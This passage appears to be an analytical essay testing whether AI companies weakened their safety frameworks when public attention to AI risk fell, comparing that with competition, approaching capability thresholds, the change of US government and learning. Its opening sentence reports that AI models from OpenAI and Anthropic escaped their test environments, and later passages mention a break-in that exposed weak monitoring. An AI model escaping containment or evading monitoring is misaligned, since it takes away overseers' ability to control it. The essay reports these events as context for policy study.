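In July, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers this alongside nationwide protests against data centres and an open letter calling for controls on the pace of development. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September brought the danger of extinction into the news. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) said his departure had propelled AI risk into the public eye, and ran a headline after the November midterms saying they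 had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. The Center campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge of public concern.

The surge was clearest in news about severe risks and much weaker in what people expected from AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

### A simple count

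As a small example of how to test whether weakening follows a fall in attention, we use the 38 months from October 2023, just after Anthropic published the first framework, to November 2026. We count a month as low-attention if fewer than 40 percent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. For months when YouGov did not ask, we assume that concern changed at a steady rate between readings and stayed above 40 percent after June 2025. The twelve months from May 2024 to April 2025 are therefore low-attention, and the other 26 are high-attention.

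The events are revisions with a clear main direction. Six weakened a framework:

- Anthropic, October 2024
- OpenAI, April 2025
- Anthropic, May 2025
- xAI, August 2025
- Google DeepMind, September 2025
- Anthropic, February 2026

Four changes made safety measures stricter. Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic strengthened their frameworks in April 2026, and OpenAI tightened its practice that August. This count leaves out revisions too mixed to classify, such as xAI's in June 2026.

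| | Low-attention months | High-attention months |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 12 (32%) | 26 (68%) |
| Weakenings | 2 | 4 |
| Strengthenings | 0 | 4 |

Two of the six weakenings fell in the low months, close to the 1.9 (about 32 percent) expected if attention made no difference. On this count, companies weakened their promises no more often when the public was less concerned. All four strengthenings came in high months, as Downs would expect, but three came in a single month, before the accidents of July.

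### How to reverse the result

Reasonable people could have made different choices and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Version of the test | Low-attention months | Weakenings in those months |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 38 (32%) | 2 of 6 |
| Cut-off of 42 percent instead of 40 | 17 of 38 (45%) | 3 of 6 |
| Attention six months before each change | 12 of 38 (32%) | 4 of 6 |
| Political attention instead of YouGov's polls | 15 of 38 (39%) | 5 of 6 |
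| Pew's question about AI in general | 0 of 38 | 0 of 6 |
| Two more events | 12 of 38 (32%) | 4 of 8 |

The answer depends heavily on how long before release the companies began drafting. They take months to write a policy, so the level of public attention that matters may be the level when they started. If they started six months before release, four of the six weakenings began in months of low attention, twice as many as expected. Six months is a guess, because the companies have not said when they began drafting.

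The choice of series matters even more. The political version counts attention as low from February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, until April 2026, the month before the White House announced its new testing agreements. Five of the six weakenings fall in that period. If each had been equally likely to fall in any month, there would be about a 4 percent chance of at least five falling in that period. This is weak evidence, because it is easy to find a period with a pattern like this after seeing the dates. Three of the four strengthenings also fall in the period, so it may simply have been a busy time for revising policies.

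The higher cut-off alone changes little. But February 2026, the month of Anthropic's rewrite, would count among the low-attention months if we also treated the early-2026 question about technology as if it were about AI.

The last row adds two events from outside the frameworks, both in months when public attention was low. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Adding other events would have the opposite effect, such as the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2026, when attention was high. The result also depends on how a researcher counts Anthropic's changes, because Anthropic made three of the six weakenings, one of which was a footnote about insiders.

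The political version and the version with a lag are the best evidence for Downs. The political version also has a more plausible mechanism, because companies had good reason to watch governments that might regulate them, while few voters ranked AI high enough among issues to punish anyone. But both results depend on choices that nobody fixed before looking at the dates.

### Competition

When a company loosened its rules around the time of a rival's launch, the timing is weak evidence that competition was the reason, because the leading companies released models so often in 2025 and 2026 that nearly any date is close to a launch.

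The wording of the policies is better evidence. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind began comparing its risks with those of other companies' models in September 2025. Companies that had merely lost interest in safety would not need such specific provisions. The order also suggests that the companies may have copied one another, since a strict promise becomes less attractive once a rival has loosened its own.

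Competition does not easily explain what happened in 2026, however. Rivalry between the companies did not ease that year, but they strengthened several promises, and OpenAI held back a leading model without using its competitor clause. Constant pressure can explain why companies wanted more freedom, but not why they loosened their rules at some times and tightened them at others.

### Thresholds within reach

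If approaching thresholds caused the weakening, each company should have loosened its rules as its models got close to the relevant limit. Three of the six weakenings fit this pattern well. Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard eight days before first activating it. xAI dropped its suggested limit on hacking just after releasing a model that would have exceeded it. Anthropic removed its general pause commitment two weeks after writing that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its lower threshold for automated research. The connection is less clear for the other three, although models were improving at every company.

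This explanation makes more specific predictions than the others because it identifies the company, the rule and the rough date. It also explains why promises to publish reports held up better than promises to stop. But it doesn't predict whether a company will weaken its promise or accept the burden of keeping it when a model gets close to triggering the rule.

### The change of government

President Trump took office in January 2025, and his administration preferred rapid development to precaution. Five of the six weakenings came after that month. But 22 of the 38 months did too, so about three and a half weakenings would have come after January 2025 if they had been spread evenly over the period. All four strengthenings also came after January 2025.

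The companies' statements support this explanation more strongly than the dates do. In February 2026, Anthropic listed the government's turn towards competitiveness among its reasons, and Google cited rivalry between countries when it changed its principles. Companies may have expected voluntary promises to lead to regulation and seen less point in them when regulation began to look less likely.

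The change of president does not explain Anthropic's revision of October 2024, which widened the exception for competitors, because the revision came before the election. In May 2026 the Trump administration also became more interested in testing AI models, so its attitude at a given time probably matters more than the change of president.

The effects of falling political attention and the change of government are nearly impossible to separate because the two happened at almost the same time. A comparison with companies outside the United States could help, but most of the detailed frameworks with several versions come from American companies, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, has an American parent company.

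### Learning from experience

If companies were revising their rules because they were learning, they would have tightened some and loosened others, and cited test results or practical problems. Many revisions look like this, including Anthropic's longer interval between tests and OpenAI's new way of grading models.

Learning probably explains many of the technical changes, but fewer of the ones that gave companies more freedom to proceed. It does not explain the competitor clauses, because no test result showed that a company's safeguards should depend on what its rivals were doing. It also does not explain well why Google DeepMind removed its numbers, because the company gave no reason.

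### Anthropic in February 2026

If inattention causes a commitment to be weakened, the weakening should come when public attention is low. Anthropic removed its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, and whether attention was low then depends on which subject we measure attention to.

The public was uneasy about AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in a survey that ended the day before the rewrite. But when Gallup asked Americans in February to name the country's top problem, less than half a percent gave an answer in the technology category. FOX 13's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* reports that 29 percent named the government or political leaders.

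Anthropic itself was getting an unusual amount of attention. Mrinank Sharma, one of its safety researchers, had resigned publicly earlier that month, and in the week of the rewrite the company was in an open dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Its leaders can hardly have expected a major announcement to go unnoticed, and they published their reasons at length. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which gave journalists a much bigger story. The war cannot have caused the rewrite, which was already out, but it may have shortened the discussion.

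Anthropic therefore changed its policy while the public was paying attention to the company, but that attention may have done little to protect the old promise. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and people who followed it saw Anthropic defending limits on how its technology could be used. Few of them would have known that it had just removed a different limit.

The case gives little basis for choosing among the four rival explanations, because all four predict a weakening here and Anthropic touched on most of them when it gave its reasons.

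### OpenAI in August 2026

The August case is more useful because some of the explanations predict different outcomes for it. When a threshold threatened to delay its leading model, OpenAI slowed the model and added safeguards. Competition alone would have led it to loosen its rules. Public attention was high after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the tightening fits Downs's idea that a dramatic event revives concern. Learning could also explain it, since the break-in showed OpenAI that its monitoring was inadequate.

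OpenAI played down the break-in and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening as models improved. Its actions support this account, since many of the restrictions applied specifically to Astra and other cyber work. But a company that expects lawsuits over an accident has good reason to say it would have acted anyway.

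The effect of an accident is hard to separate from the effect of the attention it gets. OpenAI's engineers would have learned the same lesson even if no newspaper had reported the break-in, but its leaders might have been less willing to fund the remedy. A serious accident that stayed private would separate the two effects, but outsiders would not know about it.

Anthropic in February and OpenAI in August both had models near a threshold that required something expensive. Anthropic removed the requirement, while OpenAI met most of it. Nearing a threshold seems to force a company to choose between these options, and other pressures may decide which it takes. Public attention may be one of these pressures, since politicians and journalists were much more interested in severe risks in August than in February.

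The commitments also differed in how hard they were to keep. Anthropic's old policy could have required protection against theft by states, which might have taken years. OpenAI needed to delay its work by weeks and pay for more monitoring, and it may have kept its promise largely because this was manageable.

Anthropic's actions in November count against attention as the deciding factor. AI risk was more prominent then than in February, but the company did not restore its pause commitment when it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Renewed attention may help protect companies' remaining commitments without bringing back those they have withdrawn.

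### What ten changes can establish

Six weakenings are too few to reliably detect even a large effect of attention. In the original count, at least five of the six would have to fall in the twelve low-attention months for the pattern to have less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance. Even if companies were three times as likely to weaken a promise in a low-attention month as in a high-attention one, five or more would fall in those twelve months only about one time in five. Finding no pattern is therefore weak evidence that attention has no effect.

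The events are not independent either. Five companies made all ten changes, they watched one another closely, and several were preparing for the same laws. Rost warns that a comparison of six ways of governing AI supports "pattern identification, not causal inference", and the same limit applies here.

The record still rules out the claim that companies weakened their promises only after the public stopped worrying about extinction. Google DeepMind weakened its framework after concern had recovered, and Anthropic weakened its own while it was in the news. Nor did companies need a surge in public attention to strengthen a promise, as the April 2026 changes show. It remains plausible that they weakened promises because governments had become less interested, and that promises were most at risk when keeping them was about to require a sacrifice.

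If AI risk drops out of the news, the most revealing case would be a company whose model then reaches a threshold that requires expensive safeguards, with the same government in office and no recent accident.
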